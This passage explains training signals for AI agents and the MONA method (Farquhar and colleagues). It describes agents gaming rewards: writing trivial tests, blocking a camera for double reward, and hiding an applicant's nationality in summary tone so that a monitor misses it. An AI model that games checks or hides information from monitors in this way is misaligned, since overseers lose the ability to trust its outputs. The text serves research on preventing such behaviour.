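The estimated values gave feedback at every step but did worse than the final result alone. A weak checker could make the model worse than it was before training. When the tic-tac-toe program simulated only 100 games per move, the model's average result as first player against a strong opponent fell from −0.31 to −0.48, where 0 is the best achievable. With 10,000 games per move, it rose to −0.09.

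Sudoku moves can be checked against complete rules and one known answer, but shopping and refactoring rarely allow such checks. A shopper's request, for example, may leave out the size and fit dozens of products. Even a training program that has the target product on record can't determine whether opening a competing product's page was a waste of time or sensible research. The value of a search also depends on what the shop stocks, which the agent can't find out in advance.

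In refactoring, no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. There is seldom one best design, and an edit's value may depend on later edits. Yuan and colleagues describe less structured tasks as an open problem. Training on the puzzles improved shopping performance only slightly, with their best model raising WebShop success from 1.4% to 2.2%.

### Approval instead of later results

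Where no solver exists, an overseer can judge each action, as in myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), mentioned earlier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. Ordinary training credits an action with the discounted return from that step onward. MONA counts only the action's immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

rₜ + approvalₜ

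The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be, so it must not depend on what happens afterwards. An agent trained this way can still make long-term plans, but it has an incentive to learn only plans that look good to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, a language model agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, because these were easier to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on held-out tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass credit from the code back to the tests, and the agent wrote better code while earning less measured reward.

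In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. The agent trained with MONA did not learn to signal nationality through tone.

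The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent can block the camera with one box and earn reward for both. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The agent gamed the reward again when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the agent finish each episode and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. This makes many of the step scores that developers now use unsuitable as approval. For example, both AgentPRM methods learn their scores from what happened after similar actions, so they can reward an early step for setting up a later exploit.

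Milestone rewards have the same weakness under ordinary training. In the earlier example, the agent can learn to accept an unwanted subscription because doing so speeds up checkout. Under MONA, the click that accepts the subscription gets no credit for the later checkout reward and is rewarded only according to the overseer's judgment of it. Setting γ to 0 without adding approval would also keep the checkout reward from reinforcing that click, but then the search that found the right sneakers would get no reward for making the purchase possible.

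Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Their example is "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made it. In the loan task, the loss was harmless because the MONA agent gave up only the accuracy that came from using nationality. In a task with a reliable final check, MONA might prevent useful discoveries while adding little protection.

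The method also does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

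Agents in the grid could still behave as intended when approval was noisy, although they had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Learning the approval from data may be harder. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast in the grid and then replaced the ideal overseer with learned models. The agents did not resume blocking the camera, but training had not optimised them enough to perform well.
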